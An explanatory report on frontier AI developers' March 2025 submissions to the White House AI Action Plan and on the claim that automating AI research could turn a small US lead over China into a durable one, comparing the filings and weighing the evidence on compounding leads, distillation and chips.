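# AI developers' policy submissions and the claim of a national-security race to automated AI research

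## The 2025 call for comments and the terms of the debate

In early 2025 the leading US AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote to the White House to say that very powerful AI was near and that China was close behind. These companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They asked for help with electricity, building permits and chip export rules, and some asked for relief from state AI laws.

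People disagree about the companies' motives for these requests. Many in the industry expect AI systems to take over designing, building and testing new AI systems, which might let a country turn a small lead into a large one. Skeptics suspect that companies make such claims mainly to win government favor. The timing complicates that suspicion, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not explicitly mention automated AI research in their main March 2025 filings, and OpenAI made it central to its policy papers only in 2026.

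### The order and the request

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. Published in the Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser 180 days to write an action plan for carrying out this policy. They also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind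 any actions that conflicted with the new policy.

The call for comments followed on February 6, when the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Responses were voluntary, open to anyone, and due by March 15. Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages, which had to include a statement that the government might reuse the contents in the plan without attribution. This condition makes influence harder to trace, because the White House could copy a company's sentence into the plan without crediting the company.

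The administration had also set the vocabulary before any company replied. According to the notice, the plan would serve American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Companies that wrote about dominance and red tape in March 2025 were therefore partly repeating the notice's language, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they would have written unprompted. The foundation suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, export controls, national security and risks. AI that does AI research was not among them, but respondents could raise any AI policy topic, so a company that left it out chose to do so.

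### DeepSeek's R1

The request went out during a scare over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of a hedge fund. On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On mathematics and coding tests, R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then about four months old. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It had also put the final training run of R1's base model at under $6 million of chip time, which excluded all the earlier research and experiments. On January 27, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any US company. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

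Some people took R1 as proof that export controls on chips had failed, while others took it as a reason to tighten them or to free American companies from domestic rules. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, found worry about China's progress in nearly every submission it reviewed, and OpenAI cited DeepSeek by name. R1 was good evidence of how fast a Chinese laboratory could follow an American one, but it was little evidence of whether AI systems would soon improve themselves. An argument that joins the two claims needs separate support for each.

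### Who wrote in

NITRD, the federal office that collected the comments, counted 10,068 after removing duplicates and off-topic letters. The law firm Mintz (2025) had reported 8,755 on March 21. The White House (2025) published the comments in late April. Paul McCartney, New York's governor Kathy Hochul and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had all written or co-signed comments, according to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025).

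The best breakdown is in *The People Have Spoken* (2025), for which Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka sorted all 10,068 responses with a language model and corrected some of the results by hand.

| Group | Responses |
|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 |
| Other technology companies and venture capital firms | 249 |
| Everyone else | 9,318 |
| Set aside as unserious, off-topic or too vague | 485 |

The "Big Tech" group is broad and includes Verizon, Uber and Lockheed Martin as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. "Everyone else" covers private individuals, universities, charities, governments, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo.

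IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, counted comments from about 755 organizations and more than 9,000 individuals. Nearly all of the individuals were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work. Still, the plan that the White House published in July 2025 leaves out copyright.

### Why companies answer, and what an answer shows

Replying takes a frontier developer some staff time and requires a little candor. In return, the developer can offer ready-made language to the people drafting the plan, who depend on industry for much of their technical knowledge. A filing also serves as a public declaration of the developer's aims. On March 13, the day it filed its proposals, OpenAI (2025) posted a summary of them on its website, where reporters, customers and members of Congress could read it.

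The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which requires lobbyists to register and report what they do, also makes an exception for such letters. According to the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page for the act, a reply to a Federal Register notice is not a "lobbying contact" if the sender directs it to the official named in the notice. A company could argue its whole case to the White House this way and, if it did nothing else, have no contact to disclose.

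The request for information did not oblige the drafters to respond to the companies' comments. An agency writing a binding rule, by contrast, must consider and respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court held in 2015 (quoted in Federal Register, 2021). The foundation promised only that the drafters would consider comments, and IAPP points out that the plan is advisory and has no force of law. So there is no official reply explaining why the White House accepted some ideas and dropped others.

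Research on binding rules gives a rough sense of how much comments can matter. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies and used language models to match the claims in them to changes in the final rules. When an agency modified a provision, it adopted the wording of about 11% of the matched comments and paraphrased the substance of another 12%. When it added a provision, the shares were 26% and 32%. These shares cover only comments that match a provision that changed, so an ordinary comment is less likely to be adopted. Shared wording also does not prove that a comment caused a change, since the agency may already have been planning it.

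*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The paper's own analysis of 2,664 comments on 40 federal dockets concerning AI found little sign of "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying a mass of technical material. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which suggests that companies leave the legal research to the associations that represent them.

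Industry has large advantages in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony, and Tran and colleagues do not conclude that it is weak. Some of its spending is public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and about $37 million since the start of 2024, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Election spending is larger. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in donations from AI companies and a few of their executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. The center advocates tighter campaign finance rules, though its total is a sum of donations rather than an opinion.

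Companies can also ask for different things in private than they do in public. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported from documents that in 2023 OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its coming AI law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails on AI.

A submission is therefore good evidence of what a company would put its name to on a given date, but poor evidence of whether the company was sincere, what else it wanted, or whether it influenced policy. Even a request that the government later granted proves little about influence by itself, because the administration may already have wanted the same thing. Since the developers all answered the same notice under the same page limit, a reader can also compare their submissions with each other and with what the companies wrote later.

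### From AI assistance to recursive self-improvement

Much of the argument depends on phrases that can mean very different things. "Automated AI research", for example, can mean anything from a system that tunes a piece of code to one that runs a laboratory. Separating four steps makes the debate easier to follow.

At the lowest level of automation, a person does the research and hands parts of it to an AI. For example, an engineer whose training run has crashed pastes the error message into a chatbot, reads the suggested cause, decides whether to believe it and fixes the code.

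The next kind of AI does research tasks under direction. A person chooses the goal and how to score success, and the system does the rest. One example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It writes programs, tests them and builds on the best. It found a way to make one piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AI was already speeding up AI development in this case, but people picked the target and the gain was small.

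An automated researcher would choose its own questions, design and run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next, while people at most reviewed its work. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024, was an early and crude attempt. It proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted papers about them, but it started from templates that people supplied and made elementary mistakes.

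In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a successor that is better at AI research, that successor builds a better one again, and so on, without people doing the essential work. In a hypothetical case, one model designs and trains the next in six months, that one produces its own successor in three, and the third needs only six weeks. An automated researcher does not guarantee this, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and experiments would still need chips, electricity and time.

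Companies now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean both the partial acceleration they already see and the full loop. A claim that it has begun may therefore be true of the partial acceleration but provide little evidence about the full loop.

### Preemption, export controls and permitting

Preemption, one of three policy terms that recur in the companies' requests, means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A developer usually sells one model nationwide, so the strictest state's rules can determine its costs everywhere. Preemption would replace up to fifty sets of rules with one. Developers would gain even more if Congress set aside the state rules and put little or nothing in their place.

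Export controls are US rules that limit the sale abroad of advanced chips, the machines that make them and sometimes the weights of AI models. They give companies that only build models an advantage over Chinese rivals by limiting those rivals' computing power. But companies that also sell chips or rent out computing abroad can lose customers under these rules, which is one reason the industry's requests differed.

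Permitting covers the federal, state and local approvals, including environmental reviews, that a builder needs for data centers, power plants and transmission lines. Permitting delays cost developers money because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, and a developer that has already bought chips earns nothing from them while they sit unused for lack of a building or a power line.

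## What the March 2025 submissions predicted

In their March 2025 submissions to the White House, Anthropic predicted a date for much more capable AI and OpenAI did not. Neither company mentioned automated AI research, but at least one other group that responded to the same call for submissions did.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic (2025) sent its ten-page filing on March 6. It used the term "powerful AI" for systems with four properties:

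- They match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- They can use everything that a person doing digital work can use, from text, audio and video to a mouse, a keyboard and the internet.
- They reason through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks, and ask for clarification when they need it, as a good employee would.
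- They control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. Amodei's list also included a developer's ability to run millions of copies of such a system at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would turn one good artificial researcher into a huge research staff. The filing's definition leaves out both the copies and the speed, so it points less directly toward automated AI research.

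Anthropic's claims about timing varied in strength. In the filing, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It was more definite that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", whose term ends in January 2029. On its website, it went further and wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, but Amodei had written there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

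Anthropic gave little evidence for the date. The filing refers to "current research trajectories", and the website adds that the company's newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its coding tool, Claude Code, were more capable and autonomous than earlier systems. This is evidence of fast progress, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should fall in 2027 rather than 2030. The date still mattered to the company's requests. Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and it proposed a national target for new power with the same deadline.

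As of December 2026, the period Anthropic named has only just begun. The deadline for the website's forecast is months away, and the claim about the administration has two more years to run, so neither has been proved wrong. The filing's wording, "could emerge as soon as", is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it would still be true if no such system appeared by the end of 2027. Leading models already meet parts of the definition, most clearly in mathematics and software. It is harder to judge whether any system meets all of it, because Anthropic did not specify how many disciplines count as "most" or how reliably a system must complete a task that takes weeks.

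### OpenAI's scaling principles

OpenAI's filing of March 13 is a letter and a set of proposals from its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025). He wrote that America's AI sector was approaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but he didn't define the term or say when AGI would arrive. His opening paragraphs give only one deadline, in describing the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030". He wrote more vaguely that AI itself could raise productivity significantly over the next decade.

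Instead of a date, Lehane offered three "scaling principles" about how AI improves. One is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore multiplies the resources required. If one step takes ten units of computing, the next takes a hundred and the one after that a thousand. On its own, this principle implies diminishing returns. Lehane answered that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning it grows faster than doubling at any constant rate, but he gave no evidence for this.

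He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. His example was the price per token, the small chunk of text developers charge for, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At a tenfold drop per year, the price would have fallen only about 30-fold in a year and a half.

The remaining principle is that the calendar time needed to improve an AI model "keeps decreasing". Lehane's evidence was how long computers take to beat people at a benchmark, a standard test of some ability. This used to take about 20 years from the test's release, then five, and now takes one or two. He saw no reason for the trend to stop soon.

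This is as close as OpenAI came to describing self-improvement. Lehane named no cause. AI speeding up AI research would shorten the time needed to improve a model, but several other explanations are possible. Developers were spending far more on chips and researchers, and they now start working on a new benchmark almost as soon as it appears. The time it takes to beat a test is also a loose measure of the time it takes to improve a model.

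Even if all computing costs fell tenfold a year, which is more than Lehane claimed, the logarithmic relationship would produce steady progress. A developer with a fixed budget would have ten times the effective resources each year, and intelligence would rise by the same amount each year. If the budget also doubled every year, the yearly gains would be larger but still equal to one another. Progress would accelerate only if spending or efficiency grew at a rising rate. Automated AI research is one thing that could cause this, but Lehane did not bring it up at this point in the argument.

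OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published the rules about logarithms and costs in a blog post the month before, together with the line about super-exponential value. The post did not include the claim about calendar time, which OpenAI added in its submission. Lehane then predicted that AGI would create a "flywheel" in which freedom leads to productivity, prosperity and more innovation. This loop would run through the whole economy rather than through an AI laboratory.

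### What others wrote

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains no forecast of powerful AI. Google mentioned "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" once, as a reason for the government to lead on standards and national security. Its predictions were about demand for computing and electricity. It wrote that the computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months, and it cited a projection that AI data centers worldwide would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power in 2026 than in 2024. In its blog post announcing the filing, Google called AI "a breakthrough in how we make breakthroughs". Its examples were health care and scientific discovery, and in the filing it asked for federal money to apply AI to the physical and life sciences. Google did not extend the idea to AI research in either document.

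On March 17, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) noted that Meta, unlike its peers, had not publicized its proposals. Meta did give a copy to the technology newsletter Platformer, whose *America crafts an AI action plan* reports Meta's central argument, that the United States cannot "win the AI race against China" without open source models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and it warned that export controls on such models would let DeepSeek set the standard for the world. This argument is about which country's models other people build on, and it would hold even if AI stopped improving.

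Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, compared AI to electricity, machine tools and digital computing in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate that May. All of these took decades to spread through the economy, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a sudden jump.

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, also made no forecast. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) cited DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that other nations could catch up if the US government neglected competitiveness. They were mainly concerned that rules on model development would hurt startups, some of which have no lawyer on staff.

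The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors deregulation, also gave dates. It cited forecasts that "weak" AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, could emerge as early as 2026. It put "strong" AGI, which includes robots that could build a car from written instructions, at 2030. It attributed recent progress to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.

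METR, a research nonprofit that tests whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities, did write about automated AI research. Its *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with the two companies. The summary of that comment, *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), lists three facts for the government to plan around. One is that AI systems are getting better at AI research and development, "in a feedback loop that could be very destabilizing". METR asked for standards on when developers should test for "automated AI R&D" and for measurements of how far the leading developers had already automated their own research.

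In the table below, the entries for Meta reflect only what Platformer reported, and those for a16z and METR reflect their published summaries.

| Respondent | Date for powerful AI | AI building AI | China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | As soon as late 2026 or 2027; "during this Administration" | No | Yes | Federal testing of models, tighter chip controls, laboratory security, power |
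| Lehane for OpenAI | None, but "approaching" AGI | No, but faster and faster improvement | Yes, throughout | Relief from state laws, chip exports to friendly countries, copyright, infrastructure |
| Google | None | No | Only on patents | Power, "balanced" export controls, relief from state laws, access to data |
| Meta, in Platformer | None | No | Yes | No export controls on open models, copyright |
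| Ramaswamy and colleagues for a16z | None | No | Yes | Federal lead over the states, rules on harms rather than on development |
| METR | None | Yes | No | Testing standards, security, preparation for reporting and oversight rules |

### The missing claim

Word counts confirm the omission for the three developers whose full filings were public by mid-March. The counts cover the main text, excluding footnotes and web addresses.

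| Word or phrase | Anthropic | Lehane for OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recursive" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "self-improve", "self-improvement" and so on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "automate", "automated", "automation" | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "AGI" or "artificial general intelligence" | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| "China" or "Chinese" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| "PRC" (People's Republic of China) | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) | 0 | 12 | 0 |
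| "DeepSeek" | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| "race" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

None of the five uses of "automate" and related words refers to AI research. Anthropic used them in passages about government services and about its analysis of how customers use Claude. Google used them in passages about immigration rules that cover robotics experts and about security checks on government software.

OpenAI's submission uses the word "race" only once, where Lehane wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can train on any data while American companies lose fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. He was describing a loss caused by copyright restrictions, not by a rival's AI learning to improve itself. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media (2025) that OpenAI's talk of Chinese models was a "competitive play", since free models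 like DeepSeek's threaten its business.

A count can miss an idea that an author puts in other words, and Anthropic came close to describing automated AI research in two passages. Its definition of powerful AI describes a system that has the skill of a Nobel laureate in computer science and works alone for weeks. Such a system could presumably do AI research, so the definition implies some automation of the field, though Anthropic did not say so. The other passage is about the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. Anthropic explained that the H20 is good at generating text, and that developers now improve their best models partly by having them generate text during reinforcement learning. A model's output helps to train a model here, but people still design the training. Anthropic referred to its industry's own "R&D" when it warned that a shortage of electricity might force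 developers to postpone it.

### Why the companies may have left it out

The audience is one possible explanation. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) describes officials who were scrapping or reshaping Biden's safety policies and wanted above all to beat China. Mentioning AI that improves itself can easily sound like a safety warning. The companies did choose their words carefully. "Safety" appears three times in OpenAI's filing and once in Google's, and Platformer found it nowhere in Meta's. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented the risks of AI as matters of national security.

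But officials who cared most about beating China might have welcomed a version of the claim in which the first country to automate AI research would pull away from the rest. Amodei had made roughly this argument in a January essay on DeepSeek. Anthropic also took positions that the administration might dislike. It asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute and wrote that the government should require developers to test their systems if evidence of critical national security risks emerged. The Foundation for American Innovation, writing for the same officials, proposed restoring a version of the disclosure rule that Trump had just revoked. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50* noted that the administration had so far taken few positions on AI development and safety, so the companies could have misjudged what it wanted. Their audience seems to explain the companies'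 vocabulary better than their omission of the claim.

The people who write such filings may simply be cautious. Lehane ran OpenAI's public policy, not its research, and he wrote that his proposals came from the company's earlier *Economic Blueprint*, with an update on copyright. A team reusing an existing document has little reason to add a speculative claim about research. Anthropic also wrote more cautiously in its filing ("could emerge") than on its website ("we expect"). But OpenAI's team was not cautious about everything, since it predicted the end of the AI race over copyright law.

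Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticized companies' lobbying more harshly. In his April talk *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel (2025) accused companies including Anthropic and Microsoft of exaggerating by presenting regulation as surrender to China. He urged people in AI to demand that companies' lobbying match their public statements on safety. The accusation of exaggeration fits Anthropic's filing poorly, given its position on required testing, but on automated AI research there is a gap between what companies say publicly and how they lobby.

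The companies may also not have needed the claim. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) asked for "priority actions", and a company could justify most of those without a theory of how AI will develop. Rising demand was reason enough to ask for electricity. Lehane argued for relief from state laws by citing 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Google made many of the same requests as OpenAI and forecast almost nothing. Raising automated AI research might even have hurt the companies, since METR used it to argue for measurements inside them and for preparing rules on reporting and outside oversight.

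This last explanation fits OpenAI's submission well but Anthropic's less well. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to widen the American lead, and the prospect of AI speeding up AI research would have made that lead look more valuable. Its chief executive had already made this connection in public. Caution or a guess about the audience probably influenced Anthropic's filing to some extent, but it is unclear from the text which did.

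## How a small lead over China was said to become decisive

The claim that Anthropic and OpenAI left out of their March 2025 filings was already in print. In January, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, suggested that AI systems able to help build smarter AI might turn a temporary American lead over China into a lasting one. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

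1. AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work will arrive within a few years.
2. Such AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.
3. A small lead will therefore grow into a large gap in capability.
4. The country with that lead will gain a lasting military and economic advantage.
5. China is close enough behind to take the lead itself.
6. The US government controls the inputs, above all chips, that decide who leads.

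Amodei's essay contains all six in some form, but he was much surer of some than of others.

### What Amodei argued

Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. Earlier that month, he had written *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that AI would likely become the most powerful and strategic technology in history.

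The DeepSeek essay describes two possible worlds. If China gets millions of chips, both it and the United States will have powerful AI. Amodei feared that China would then pull ahead even if the two countries' AI were equally good, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China can't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have powerful AI, at least for a while.

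Amodei brought up self-improvement only in this second case, the American monopoly. He wrote that it was unclear whether the monopoly would last, but that there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." He was more certain about chips, writing that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of them. His case for the controls did not depend on self-improvement, because he feared a China with equal AI either way.

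Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarianism with it, and that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

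Amodei had called this a possibility, but by May 2026 Anthropic had dropped the hedge. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes a loop in which a laboratory with more chips runs more experiments and so finds more improvements to its methods, with the effect growing stronger as models do more of the research. Anthropic wrote that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage," and then into a durable lead. It wanted the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and it asked for policies based on this reasoning.

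### A worked example

Whether a lead compounds depends on how capability grows. Suppose that *t* months from now the leader's capability is 1/(24 − *t*) and a follower's is 1/(30 − *t*). The follower then reaches each level six months after the leader. The table compares this case with two others that have the same starting ratio of capabilities and the same six-month lag.

| How capability grows | Leader ÷ follower, month 0 | Month 12 | Month 22 |
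|---|---|---|---|
| At a rising rate: 1/(24 − *t*) against 1/(30 − *t*) | 1.25 | 1.5 | 4 |
| By the same percentage each month | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| By the same amount each month: 30 + *t* against 24 + *t* | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.13 |

If the growth rate rises in step with capability, as it would if better AI sped up research in proportion, the leader improves by about 4% a month at the start, 8% a month after a year and 50% a month by month 22. The follower, six months behind, is still improving by only 12.5% a month in month 22. Under steady exponential growth, a six-month lead gives the same proportional advantage at the end as at the beginning, however fast the growth.

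Even if the follower halves its lag to three months by month 22 through copying, the ratio is 2.5 instead of 4, and the follower is still further behind in relative terms than when it started. To hold the ratio at 1.25, it would have to cut the lag to two weeks.

The formula can't hold for long, because it gives the leader infinite capability in month 24. Something would slow the growth first, perhaps a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, and a follower could then catch up. "Capability" also has no natural unit, so a ratio of 4 does not show what the leader could do militarily or economically.

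### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The compounding argument depends on growth at a rising rate, so evidence that AI helps with research is not enough to support it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found good support for the claim that AI systems were taking over more research tasks. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time.

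IFP found much less evidence that this help was accelerating AI progress as a whole. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its Mythos models seemed to set a new, higher trend, but benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. IFP also thought that full automation might only keep the current trend going, for instance if data ran short or if gains in mathematics didn't carry over to problems without checkable answers. A six-month lead would then stay roughly as valuable as it is today.

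The evidence has shifted somewhat since then. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored higher than Epoch's earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. That fits Amodei's account, but a single high score could also be a one-time jump.

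### How far behind China is

Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3, the base model for R1, came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. The most careful later measurement is from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. In May, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures had implied a gap of about two months.

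The difference comes from the choice of tests. On one public mathematics test, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look weak. It also put the models on a common scale, which implies that GPT-5.5 should solve a task more than nine times in ten if V4 solves it half the time, so a lead of eight months was already a wide gap in what the models could do.

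The gap also looked wide in cybersecurity. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, including on turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

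Three later estimates cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include China's strongest public models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate. Barry used Epoch's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) used a general index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and measured the gap from the day a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score.

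| Date | Source | Chinese model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Amodei | DeepSeek-V3 | His own judgment | 7–10 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models | Mozilla's report | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |

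The tests in the table differ too much to show that the lag shrank from eight months to three. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made, so even a single set of tests would misstate the gap over time. Raschka's figure also depends on the day he measured it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day afterward.

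All of these comparisons use public models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This seriously limits their use in testing the compounding argument, which depends most on the models that developers use internally to build the next generation. The worked example also shows that the gap in capability can grow even as the lag in months shrinks. The 2026 figures support the premise that China is close, but they can't show whether the American lead is compounding.

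### Copying, shared methods and chips

A lead can compound only if the leader keeps most of its gains to itself. Followers can get some of those gains through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and of using the same models as tools in their own AI research. If this is true, American AI is speeding up Chinese research too.

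Anthropic believes that stopping distillation would extend the lead considerably, but gives no estimate in months. It has a commercial reason to stress the problem, since it competes with the companies it accuses. Amodei's 2025 essay took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models. Outsiders can't distill a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, because they can't query it. A company that automated its research and held back the resulting model could therefore keep more of its lead, though it would give up the income from selling the model.

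Methods spread even without copying. Amodei thought DeepSeek could match OpenAI's o1 only because training models to reason was still new and cheap, and he expected it would "rapidly cease to be true" that several companies could build good reasoning models. That prediction has not held up well for public models. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (October 2026) reported that the model trailed only Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index.

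Chips are harder to copy. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues at Epoch. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who advocates tighter controls, cited an estimate to a Senate committee that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported, as a sign of the shortage, that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity.

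Chinese developers have stayed within months of the Americans despite having roughly a seventh of the computing power. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and distillation. Another possible explanation is that extra chips add less to a lead than Anthropic thinks. Chips could matter more if AI systems did most of the research, because a laboratory's supply of chips would then determine how many artificial researchers it could run. But the record so far can't confirm that prediction.

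### From better models to national power

The least developed part of the argument is how a better model would lead to lasting power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories, hospitals and phones. A drone fleet needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software. Bauschard wants advocates to name the specific capability that would let one side defeat the other, and to show that it would outlast the next model release.

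Amodei's own essay supports part of this objection. If China's industrial base could let it dominate with AI only equal to America's, then industry matters a great deal, and an American lead in models might only offset weaker industry. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster.

Anthropic replies that better AI also speeds up work on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and that a military can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years." The argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, which need little besides software and computers. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government with sole access to such a model could exploit the flaws it found before anyone fixed them. Defenders could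 remove much of that advantage by fixing the flaws, so the example is better evidence that a lead could be dangerous for some months than that it could be permanent.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic prefers to describe a continuing contest, which is in tension with its claim that a lead compounds and becomes durable.

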